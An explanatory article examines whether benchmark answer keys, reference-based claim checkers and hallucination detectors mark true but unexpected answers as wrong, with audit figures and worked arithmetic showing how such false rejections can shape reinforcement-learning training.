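# Do factuality and anti-hallucination training penalize correct but unexpected answers?

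## What is a correct but unexpected answer, and how are answers scored for truth?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Developers try to prevent this by scoring answers for truth when they test and train a model. Few scoring programs can check the truth directly, so most rely on a substitute: a stored solution, a set of documents, or a measure of the model's confidence. A true answer can score lower whenever the substitute is wrong or incomplete. It remains unsettled whether this affects surprising true answers more than ordinary ones, and whether it trains models to keep to safe answers.

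UGPhysics, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of undergraduate physics, includes a question about a particle on a spring, slowed by drag. At one strength of drag, called critical damping, the particle settles as fast as it can without swinging past its resting point. The question is whether the particle could sometimes get back to that point sooner under weaker drag. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes, but the stored answer was no, so the scorer marked the model wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the item for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, and the reviewer faulted the stored answer. Critical damping gives the fastest return only if overshoot is ruled out, and a weakly damped particle can reach the resting point sooner and swing past it. The reviewer guessed that the question's writer had meant to include "without overshoot" and left the words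 out.

The model's "yes" was a correct but unexpected answer because it was true and the people who built the test had not anticipated it. The term also covers true answers that the available documents, the grader, or most of the model's other answers give no reason to expect.

### Hallucination and the training against it

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. Its researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Other researchers use the word for text that departs from a source document, or for answers in which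 the model admits doubt. Training against hallucination may therefore penalize answers for lacking support or confidence rather than for being false.

A model first learns by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI points out that nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. Developers add judgments about truth afterwards, mainly by three methods.

The simplest method is fine-tuning on chosen answers. People or another model write or select good answers to many questions, and training on those answers makes the model more likely to produce similar text. If a fact-checking program screens the candidate answers, the model doesn't train on any true answer that the program rejects.

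Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labeled, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Developers can do this directly, or they can first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Either way, a model trained on a mislabeled pair would learn the error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists mislabeled pairs from tests that also use labeled pairs, including one in which the preferred answer invented formatting commands and the rejected answer used the correct ones.

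In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a score tells it which to favor. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, describe a common arrangement for mathematics. The model samples several answers to one question, called rollouts. A verifier, meaning any program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct, compares each rollout with the stored answer and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then converts each reward *r* into an "advantage", which measures how the rollout did against its siblings:

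*advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely in future, and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the verifier accepts three of four rollouts and rejects the fourth, which is also true. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the rejected one about −1.73. The model learns to avoid a true answer, and the penalty is large because only that rollout was rejected. If the verifier rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

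A model can also decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. A score that counts only correct answers gives no credit for abstention, and OpenAI says this is why models guess.

### Three stand-ins for truth

An answer key is the set of stored answers against which a benchmark or training set marks responses. Marking can fail because the key is wrong or because the comparison with it is faulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an early benchmark item whose writer entered from memory 2.197 microseconds as the half-life of the muon, a short-lived particle. That figure is the muon's mean lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. In the other kind of failure, the key may be right but the grader doesn't recognize an equivalent answer. Ansari and colleagues found a rule-based grader that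 gave zero credit to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as (√6/18)P. A better grader would fix the rope error but not the muon error, because it would still compare responses with the wrong number.

Checks against documents suit longer answers, which have no single stored solution. A typical program splits the answer into separate claims and looks for each one in an encyclopedia, in search results or in a text that the user supplied. A support-based check counts a claim as wrong unless the documents support it, whereas a contradiction-based check counts it as wrong only if the documents contradict it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reference faithfulness, whether the reference supports a statement, from factual correctness, whether the statement is true of the world. A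 support-based check works well for a contract summary, where the user wants faithfulness. For an open question about the world, the same check can reject a true statement because the documents don't include it.

Hallucination detectors use the model's own behavior, rather than an answer key or documents, to estimate whether an answer is made up. The methods that Valjakka and colleagues survey mostly sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ, or read the model's internal activity. The reasoning behind sampling is that invented details tend to vary between attempts, as the three dissertation titles did, while facts the model has learned tend to recur. Detectors therefore measure something closer to consistency or confidence than to truth. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 recent hallucination methods, the detectors flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more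 often than confidently false ones.

### Unexpected to whom?

A correct answer is often called "surprising" for any of four reasons. It may be missing from the answer key or contradict it, have no document to support it, go against what experts or the public believe, or be one the model itself seldom gives. An answer can easily be surprising in one of these ways but not the others, and a scoring system that handles one badly may handle another well.

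In one math problem, a box drawn around a number stands for how many divisors the number has. The correct answer was 6, but the program that prepared the answer key looked for a boxed number in the written solution, as is customary for mathematics datasets, and stored the 12 inside the box. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 6 in all 20 attempts and got no credit, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 12 every time and was scored as correct. The answer 6 would not surprise a mathematician and was unexpected only in that it didn't match the key. Because Qwen3-32B gave it consistently, a detector that looks for disagreement among samples would not have flagged it.

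An answer key can also be wrong when it is based on expert work. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took reference values from prize-winning papers in student modeling contests. One problem is to find how fast the head of a "bench dragon", a procession of linked benches, can move without any handle along the chain exceeding 2 meters per second. The winning paper gave 1.406 meters per second, but it had sampled the motion only once per second and missed the peak, where one handle would reach 2.26. The correct value is 1.246, and twelve models that had found it lost marks until the benchmark's makers corrected the reference.

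Experts can also disagree with the answer key. Another task in the same benchmark is to determine whether momentum in tennis is real. The paper originally used as the only reference concluded that it is not, but 10 of the 11 prize-winning papers concluded that it is. Wu and colleagues now score answers against all the papers, so an answer that agrees with the majority gets 0.909 and one that agrees with the original reference gets 0.091. They exclude the task from their headline rankings, which is sensible because neither score measures truth.

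An undocumented answer may or may not be surprising. A pet's birthday, which OpenAI uses as an example of a fact that follows no pattern, may not appear in any text, but the correct date would surprise nobody. A laboratory result from yesterday is also undocumented, and it may prove a textbook wrong. A support-based check treats both answers the same way because neither is documented.

A model can sometimes produce a correct answer but seldom does. Kim and colleagues rephrased questions that two models had answered wrongly. Some questions never drew a correct answer. Among those that did, the median question drew one from only about 17% of 30 rephrasings for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. Any method that relies on what the model usually produces would penalize these correct answers.

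### TruthfulQA: a key that favors unpopular truths

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an influential benchmark, was an attempt to reward models for contradicting popular belief. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. To find such questions, Lin, Hilton and Evans tested candidates on that model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Each question comes with sets of true and false reference answers and a supporting source.

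TruthfulQA scores answers by literal truth. A claim that holds only within a tradition, such as one about the character of people born under Libra, counts as false, and "I don't know" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. TruthfulQA attributes this to larger models being better at reproducing their training text, including its misconceptions.

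True answers to many of these questions were unexpected both because they contradicted a common belief and because the target model did not reliably give them. They still score well because the reference answers contradict the same belief. Training toward such reference answers would push a model away from popular consensus, so scoring for truth does not always favor the conventional answer. But Lin and colleagues hold claims to roughly the standard of scientific articles or Wikipedia and expect true ones to have reliable public evidence, so the benchmark offers little protection for truths that experts have not yet accepted. The reference answers are also fallible. Two outside checks disagreed with 6% to 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of those disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. *HalluLens* (2025) later noted wrong or outdated reference answers.

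### False rejection and false acceptance

A verifier can mark a correct answer wrong, which is a false rejection, or mark a wrong answer correct, which is a false acceptance. These terms are clearer than "false positive", which the technical literature uses for both errors. Valjakka and colleagues study hallucination detection, so their false positive is a correct answer that a labeler calls hallucinated, which is a false rejection. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for programs that repair software, a false positive is an incorrect submission that passes, which is a false acceptance. Xu and colleagues call a rejected correct answer a false negative. Comparing "false positive rates" across these papers would therefore confuse the two errors.

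The two errors can occur at different rates. On one group of tasks, *SWE-Cycle* compared a judge's verdicts with those of a test script, which it treated as the truth. When the judge could see the reference solution, its false acceptance rate was 8.7% and its false rejection rate was 0.3%. Without the reference, the rates were 14.3% and 0.2%. In that setting, at least, seeing the reference made the judge less likely to accept a wrong solution and barely more likely to reject a correct alternative.

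### What a "yes" would require

Factuality training penalizes correct but unexpected answers, in the sense that should worry anyone, only if three things hold together.

1. Verifiers reject surprising true answers more often than ordinary true answers.
2. Those rejections reach training.
3. The model changes its behavior as a result, giving fewer surprising truths than it otherwise would.

To show that scoring penalizes unexpected answers, a study must compare how often correct answers with unusual and familiar content are rejected, while holding form constant. A high overall rate of false rejection is not enough. Xu and colleagues re-examined about 226,000 mathematics responses that a widely used rule-based verifier had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% of those responses were correct. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, so the finding is mainly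 evidence that the verifier rejects correct answers in an unusual form.

Most audits of answer keys, including the one that found the damping question, concern tests, and a wrong mark on a test doesn't change the model. Wrong marks matter once developers use the same key or verifier to compute rewards, filter training examples, or choose between versions of a model. Wu and colleagues, for example, propose using their own benchmark score as a reward for reinforcement learning. If the bench-dragon reference had not been corrected, a model would have been given credit for the impossible speed. Ansari and colleagues warn in general terms that optimizing for flawed benchmarks may penalize correct reasoning.

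Changed behavior is the hardest of the three to show. If false rejections follow no pattern, they may only slow learning, an effect Xu and colleagues derive mathematically and observe in experiments. For a model to become more conventional, the rejected answers must share a feature it can learn to avoid, and the avoidance must carry over to questions it has not seen.

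## How often does a wrong answer key mark a correct answer wrong?

Reviewers who rechecked well-known benchmarks have found faults in anywhere from about a tenth to more than half of the questions. Correct answers are marked wrong less often than that, because some faults are vague questions or missing assumptions, and a wrong key can reject a correct answer only when the model gives one. An audit's definition of a fault therefore matters as much as the percentage it reports.

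### Exams written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions written by specialists in dozens of academic subjects. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research conflicted with 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the stored answers, and pointed to rushed review as a cause. The exam's organizers then ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

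The correct answers at risk of being marked wrong in FutureHouse's audit were mostly conventional ones. A model would have lost the mark for repeating a published finding, which only the person who wrote the key would have found unexpected. Comparing keys with the literature can't identify a key that rejects a true but unpublished answer, because the literature would either agree with the key or not cover the question.

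In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and passed only the 668 items whose question and answer they judged sound. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the items that looked fixable, and internal experts settled on the final versions of 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or because an answer depended on unusual assumptions.

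Some of the 1,143 items needed repairs only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so the number of wrong answers is lower. When the stored answer did have a defect, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up roughly 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

One corrected item concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second, "draft" model propose words for it to accept or reject. The question is what share of proposals the main model should accept if the same model serves as both. The stored answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that the two roles use different chip operations, whose results differ slightly. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities that are equal in this case. The old key would have marked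 an answer derived from the definition wrong, and the new key would do the same to an answer that accounts for real hardware.

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then found more. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in June, which is 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The old version had therefore understated the models' ability but ranked them in roughly the right order.

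### Conflicting sources and rigid answers

OpenAI's SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts with 4,326 short questions. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut it to 1,000, mostly for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. They removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content. When they compared sources, 1,218 questions were left. They removed 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected other answers where they could.

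That 12% is a biased estimate for the original benchmark, because Haas and colleagues thinned out duplicates by preferring to keep questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and such questions are more likely to have bad keys. They also suspect that the question writers had poor incentives. One sign is that 119 of the original questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded.

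Removing questions on which sources conflict stops correct answers to them from being marked wrong. But one of the sources may be right, and if it is the less popular one, it gives the kind of correct answer that keys tend to miss. A benchmark without these questions scores models more fairly but cannot test whether they know such answers.

Rigid number formats lowered scores almost as much as conflicting sources did. The original instructions allowed the grading model to accept a number only if it was correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with ranges. For example, any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 degrees now counts as correct for Lilongwe. Removing the questions with conflicting sources had raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5. The ranges then raised it to 58.4, with the set of 1,073 questions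 unchanged.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an answer should be marked correct. The stored answer to a question about the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon is that she could classify 200 stars an hour. A model answered that she could classify three a minute, or 180 an hour, and the grading model gave inconsistent verdicts when it graded this answer repeatedly. Whether 180 is correct depends on how precise the figure of 200 was.

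### Telling the model's mistakes from the marker's

In the physics audit that found the damping question, Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks, and the original scorers rejected 250 of its answers. Physics doctoral students attributed 143 of the rejections (57%) to a defective question or stored answer, 95 (38%) to a grader that failed to recognize a correct response, and 12 (5%) to an error by the model.

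The 95 grader errors are false rejections by definition, and 88 of them came from two benchmarks that grade by fixed rules. Only some of the 143 benchmark errors are false rejections, because reviewers used that label whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model's answer was also wrong. In one clear false rejection, a Humanity's Last Exam question about the angles between stars asks for the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, yet the stored answer was −√2. The model answered 2 − √2, which the reviewer confirmed was correct. Another question, from the PRISM-Physics benchmark, asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed. The model replied that the information was insufficient and was marked wrong because the stored answer was 33 nanoseconds.

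The reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary assessment of each case, which may have swayed them. When two reviewers judged the same question, they chose the same label 71% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. Reviewers disagreed on only 22 of 196 questions about whether the model was at fault, so the finding that the model was seldom at fault is more reliable than the split between benchmark and grader errors.

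The reviewers checked only rejected answers, so this audit doesn't show how often a wrong answer matched a wrong key and passed, or what share of all questions are faulty. Experts did measure the share of faulty questions in two other physics benchmarks, by checking questions whether or not the model's answer had been rejected. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions they checked in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they checked in CritPt, which covers research-level physics. Many of these faults are omissions. For example, one CritPt question asks for an energy but doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. A physicist could defend either answer, but only one matches the key. After experts repaired 29 of the CMT-Benchmark questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

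Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. Their answer key is a set of automated tests that a program must pass. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, then a standard coding benchmark, was no longer useful, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Experts had already checked the benchmark, which is why its name includes "Verified", but they evidently missed these flaws.

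### Why hard questions have worse keys

Benchmark builders often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. This raises the proportion of questions with wrong answer keys, because the screening removes easy questions whose keys are correct but can keep easy questions whose keys are wrong, since models that answer those correctly are marked as failing.

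Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled with the object they show. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation photos twice, so the labels' true error rate is roughly known. By the main relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That rises to 28% among the photos that one standard image classifier gets wrong, and to 61% among those that every one of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels gets wrong.

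The arithmetic behind the concentration is short:

*share of wrong labels among survivors = share of wrong labels overall × (share of wrongly labeled photos that survive / share of all photos that survive)*

At the strictest setting, the screen keeps about 21% of the mislabeled photos but fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones, so most of the photos left are mislabeled.

Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks built this way, and the figures in *HLE-Verified* fit the pattern. On questions where reviewers had changed the text or the answer, seven leading models originally scored between 8% and 20%. After the changes they scored between 43% and 52%, and each did better on these questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. We would expect this if many of the questions had entered the exam because their keys were wrong, not because they were hard. But the scores may also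 have risen because the revisions made the questions easier, or because models had helped to find and fix the faults, which could have tilted the new keys toward answers that models tend to give.

Careful selection afterwards can undo this concentration of wrong labels. ImageNet-A also began with photos that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of a single object. Guo had one volunteer label a sample of 200 without seeing any model's output. Of the photos the volunteer could judge, 10% had wrong labels, about the same as in ordinary ImageNet. Another 60 were too unclear to judge, so the real figure could be from 7% to 37%.

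### Why bad keys account for more of a strong model's errors

As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, while the number of wrong keys stays the same. Wrong keys therefore explain a growing share of its marked errors. Suppose a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model gives the true answer with probability *p*. It loses marks in two ways. It may be right on a question with a wrong key, which happens with probability *pe*, or it may simply be wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The share of its marked errors that are in fact correct answers is then:

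*pe / (pe + 1 − p)*

| True accuracy of the model | Reported score if 10% of keys are wrong | Share of marked errors that are correct, 10% of keys wrong | Same share, 2% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% | 2% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% | 28% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% | 66% |

The last column shows that even a fairly accurate answer key becomes unreliable at identifying errors when the model is good enough. If a model is 99% accurate and one in fifty of the key's answers is wrong, two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are correct.

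The formula assumes that every question has one true answer and that the grader always recognizes it. It also assumes that the model is as likely to be right on questions with wrong keys as on the others, and that it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. Real benchmarks break all four assumptions, some of them badly.

On the exam revised by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest original score of the seven models and gained about 8 points from the corrections, while the much lower-scoring DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 11. These results cast doubt on the assumption that wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, under which stronger models would lose more points to wrong keys. If the questions with wrong keys are easier than the rest, weaker models can solve them nearly as often as stronger ones, and so lose nearly as many points.

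Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of photos that a well-known model could not classify, at first appears to strongly support the formula. For the five most accurate of 103 models, between 42% and 48% of the errors were on photos flagged as mislabeled. Human relabelers checked about half of the benchmark, and two AI judges checked the rest. On the human-checked half alone, the range is 47% to 51%.

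But a classifier can be wrong about a photo whose label is also wrong. Guo rescored the best model on the human-checked half, giving credit only for objects that people had found in the picture. About 26% of its marked errors were correct, but 13% of its marked successes were wrong, because the model and the label had both named the same object and it wasn't there. The two corrections nearly canceled, and the score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Roughly 22% of the labels on those photos were wrong, so the formula's assumptions would have implied a loss of nearly 15 points instead of one.

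The most likely reason is that the classifiers learned from ImageNet's training labels, which came from the same labeling process and probably contain the same confusions. A language model could also share a key's mistakes if it has learned the misconception behind them or has seen the key itself. The formula is best treated as a guide to how the problem grows with a model's ability when the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's.

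### When most models disagree with the key

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that an answer key is usually right even when several good models agree on a different answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight benchmarks with ten models and flagged 1,140 questions on which most of the models disagreed with the stored answer. An automated checker that could search for evidence examined 998 of these. It judged the key right in 65.4% of cases, wrong in 23.8%, and neither in the rest.

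These percentages cover only questions chosen because the models disagreed with the key, so 23.8% is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. The checker could also have made mistakes, and because it relied on search results, it may have confirmed too many keys that repeated common errors. Even so, automatically replacing the keys with the models' majority answer would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

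The cybersecurity result differs greatly from the physics audit, where the model was at fault in only 5% of rejections. Differences between the models tested probably explain part of the gap. GPT-5.6-Sol was among the strongest models available when Ansari and colleagues tested it, while the cybersecurity panel included several much smaller models, and models trained on similar text can share a misconception. The subject may also matter, because a reviewer can rederive a physics answer, whereas many cybersecurity questions ask for a classification or a recalled fact that the model either knows or doesn't.

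Berriche and colleagues conclude that disagreement among models can help decide which answer keys to check but can't establish whether a key is wrong. The same is true of item response theory, a statistical method that flags suspicious keys from the pattern of which models pass and fail each question.

### Bad tests and bad training labels

A wrong answer key in a test makes a model's score inaccurate, but people can fix the score by correcting the key and rescoring the old answers. This doesn't undo any decisions they already made based on the score. Training with a wrong key changes the model itself, and correcting the key later doesn't reverse the change.

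Wrong keys in tests and in training also do harm under different conditions. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning samples eight answers to a question with a wrong key, and all eight are correct. The verifier rejects them all, so the model learns nothing from the question. Now suppose seven are correct and the eighth happens to match the wrong key. By the advantage formula given earlier, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each correct one about −0.38, so training pushes the model toward the mistake. The first case would look worse on a test, since the model would score zero, but the second does more harm in training. A wrong key in training is therefore most dangerous when it matches a mistake the model already makes sometimes, such as a common misconception.

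Little is known about how many wrong keys reach training data, since the audits described here all examined tests. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors in training data and to use training methods that tolerate them, but they did not measure how common they are. The mathematics responses that Xu and colleagues re-examined are closer to training practice, but the false rejections they found came mainly from faulty comparison with the key, not from wrong keys.

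The rate of wrong answer keys in benchmarks is a poor guide to the rate in training data. Benchmark builders who select questions that models fail end up with more wrong keys than an unselected training set would have, which suggests that training data should have fewer of them. But a training set can be far larger than an exam, and experts probably don't check each item as closely as the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did, who still could not settle 689 of its questions.

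## How do reference-based checks score a true claim that the reference lacks?

Even accurate references leave out many true claims, so correcting a reference's mistakes can't prevent every false rejection. How often a checking program rejects those missing claims depends largely on whether it requires the reference to support a claim or only looks for contradictions. Developers also use these programs to compute rewards, so this choice can affect training as well as tests.

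### The claim-checking pipeline

Programs that check long answers mostly follow the same procedure. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies. They split each response into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. They then looked for each statement in English Wikipedia and labeled it supported or not supported. The score is a simple fraction, averaged over the responses in which the model didn't decline to answer:

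*FActScore = supported statements / all statements in the response*

People first judged each statement themselves. A language model that automated this by checking each statement against retrieved passages produced scores within 2% of theirs.

Min and colleagues argue that a statement should count as truthful relative to a source that users trust, because sources can conflict. They therefore don't claim to measure truth directly. Their definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well there.

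SAFE, a program from 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague references and drops claims that it judges irrelevant. VeriScore, introduced by Song, Kim and Iyyer in *VERISCORE* (2024), also uses a search engine but extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of events or states in the real world. Advice, opinions and fiction no longer count against a response. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its main measure of factuality.

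VeriScore penalizes short answers as well as unsupported ones. If a response makes *C* claims, the search results support *S* of them, and *K* is the typical number of claims in responses to that kind of prompt, then:

*precision P = S / C*

*recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1*

*score = 2PR / (P + R)*

Suppose *K* is 20 and a response makes 20 claims, all supported by the search results, for a score of 1. Adding five true claims that the results don't mention lowers the score to 0.89. Replacing five of the supported claims with those five lowers it to 0.75. In both cases, five invented claims would lower the score by the same amount.

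### Where a true claim gets lost

A checking program can lose a true claim as early as the step that splits the response into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check removed some verifiable claims, so those claims earned no credit. FActScore's extractor leaves pronouns in place, so a claim can begin "His notable film credits include" without naming the person. SAFE's extractor also extracts too many claims, including "My grandpa assembled a TV", which may well be true but which no website will confirm.

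Other claims lose their meaning when the program divides them. One response stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. If the program splits this claim, documents might confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. The whole claim is harder to verify, and Song and colleagues expect such long, complex claims to be judged inconclusive.

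The program or person checking a claim may also miss a document that supports it. In the study by Min and colleagues, a model wrote that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's, and the annotators wrongly marked the claim as not supported. VeriScore uses the claim as a search query and checks it against only the title, link and short extract of up to ten results. Even the top result helped settle a claim only 35.6% of the time.

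VeriScore's judging step requires the evidence to support every part of a claim. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore marked it unsupported because no search result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together.

Finally, the reference documents can be wrong or out of date. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page where a table correctly listed one award for a film, but a sentence credited the film with several. A program that retrieved only the sentence would accept the false claim and could reject the true one. *HalluLens* points out that search engines are more current than a fixed collection, though they can't find unpublished information.

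The choice of documents seems to affect rejections more than acceptances. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure, the number of supported claims per response correlated at 0.93 with the original, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. *FactAlign* describes the change as having very little impact. Some of the difference between the two correlations may be noise, because the counts of unsupported claims are smaller.

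Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the search results that VeriScore retrieved. The results supported 176 claims (55%) and contradicted only 9 (2.8%). Another 128 (40%) had at least one part with no evidence for or against it, and the results conflicted on the last 7 (2.2%). Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues grouped all claims that weren't supported into one "unsupported" category. Of the 144 claims in that category, 89% were there for lack of evidence.

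Nobody established how many of those claims were true. Song and colleagues acknowledge that short search extracts often can't show whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. They also examined 80 claims by GPT-4o, half of them supported. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia entries, while some of the unsupported ones summarized a person's achievements or a broad trend, such as Germany keeping its competitive advantage. The pipeline may therefore favor familiar content. But the unsupported claims also tended to be more complex and interpretive, which may explain the difference instead.

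Scores for obscure people are similarly hard to interpret. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Min and colleagues relate this drop to how rarely such people appear in training text. But obscure people probably also have shorter Wikipedia pages, which would confirm fewer true statements about them. The scores alone don't show how much each factor contributes to the drop.

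Incomplete references were a problem before chatbots. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, studied programs that link names in a text to Wikipedia entries. They showed paid workers the links from two programs and from the reference annotations. Depending on the dataset, between 10% and 70% of the entities that workers approved were missing from the reference. These figures may be too high, since people tend to accept the first option they see, as Ding and colleagues discuss.

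### Two definitions of a hallucination

Valjakka and colleagues define reference faithfulness and factual correctness formally. Let *R* be the reference answer and *c* a claim in the model's answer:

*Faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support any c.*

*Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if R contradicts any c, or if any c is a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false.*

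They distinguish four cases, which we can illustrate with the question "Which city does the River Yarra flow through?" The stored answer is Melbourne.

| Answer | Under faithfulness | Under factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Accepted | Accepted |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Accepted |
| Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales | Hallucination | Hallucination |
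| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The definitions differ only in how they classify the true addition. One model in the experiment did add that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, and a language-model judge applying the faithfulness rule called the answer a hallucination.

Even the factual-correctness rule relies on the reference being right, so it protects true additions to a reference but not true corrections. If the stored answer had been Sydney, for example, "Melbourne" would contradict it and fail under both definitions.

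### What happens when the judge's instructions change

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered every question, which gave 900 answers. One person labeled all of them for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labeled 300 of them. The agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.808, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

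Seven judges then labeled the same answers under different instructions. Under the faithfulness prompt, they had to flag any claim that the reference didn't support and use no outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a claim's absence from the reference didn't make it a hallucination. The table pools the answers of all three models. False rejections are a percentage of the 499 answers that the main annotator considered correct, and false acceptances are a percentage of the 401 considered hallucinated.

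| Judge | False rejections: faithfulness prompt | False rejections: factual prompt | False acceptances: faithfulness prompt | False acceptances: factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 19% | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 12% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 5% | 27% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| GPT-5-nano | 34% | 13% | 12% | 22% |
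| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

The factual-correctness prompt reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances for every judge. The tradeoff was clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.4. But with this prompt Llama-3-8B accepted about two-thirds of the hallucinated answers, so a developer with a weak judge can't fix the problem by rewording the instructions.

The two prompts also differed in length and layout, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each and tested all four on GPT-5-mini. The definition of a hallucination mattered far more than the format. The model rejected 53% and 64% of correct answers under the two faithfulness versions, and 12% and 11% under the two factual-correctness versions.

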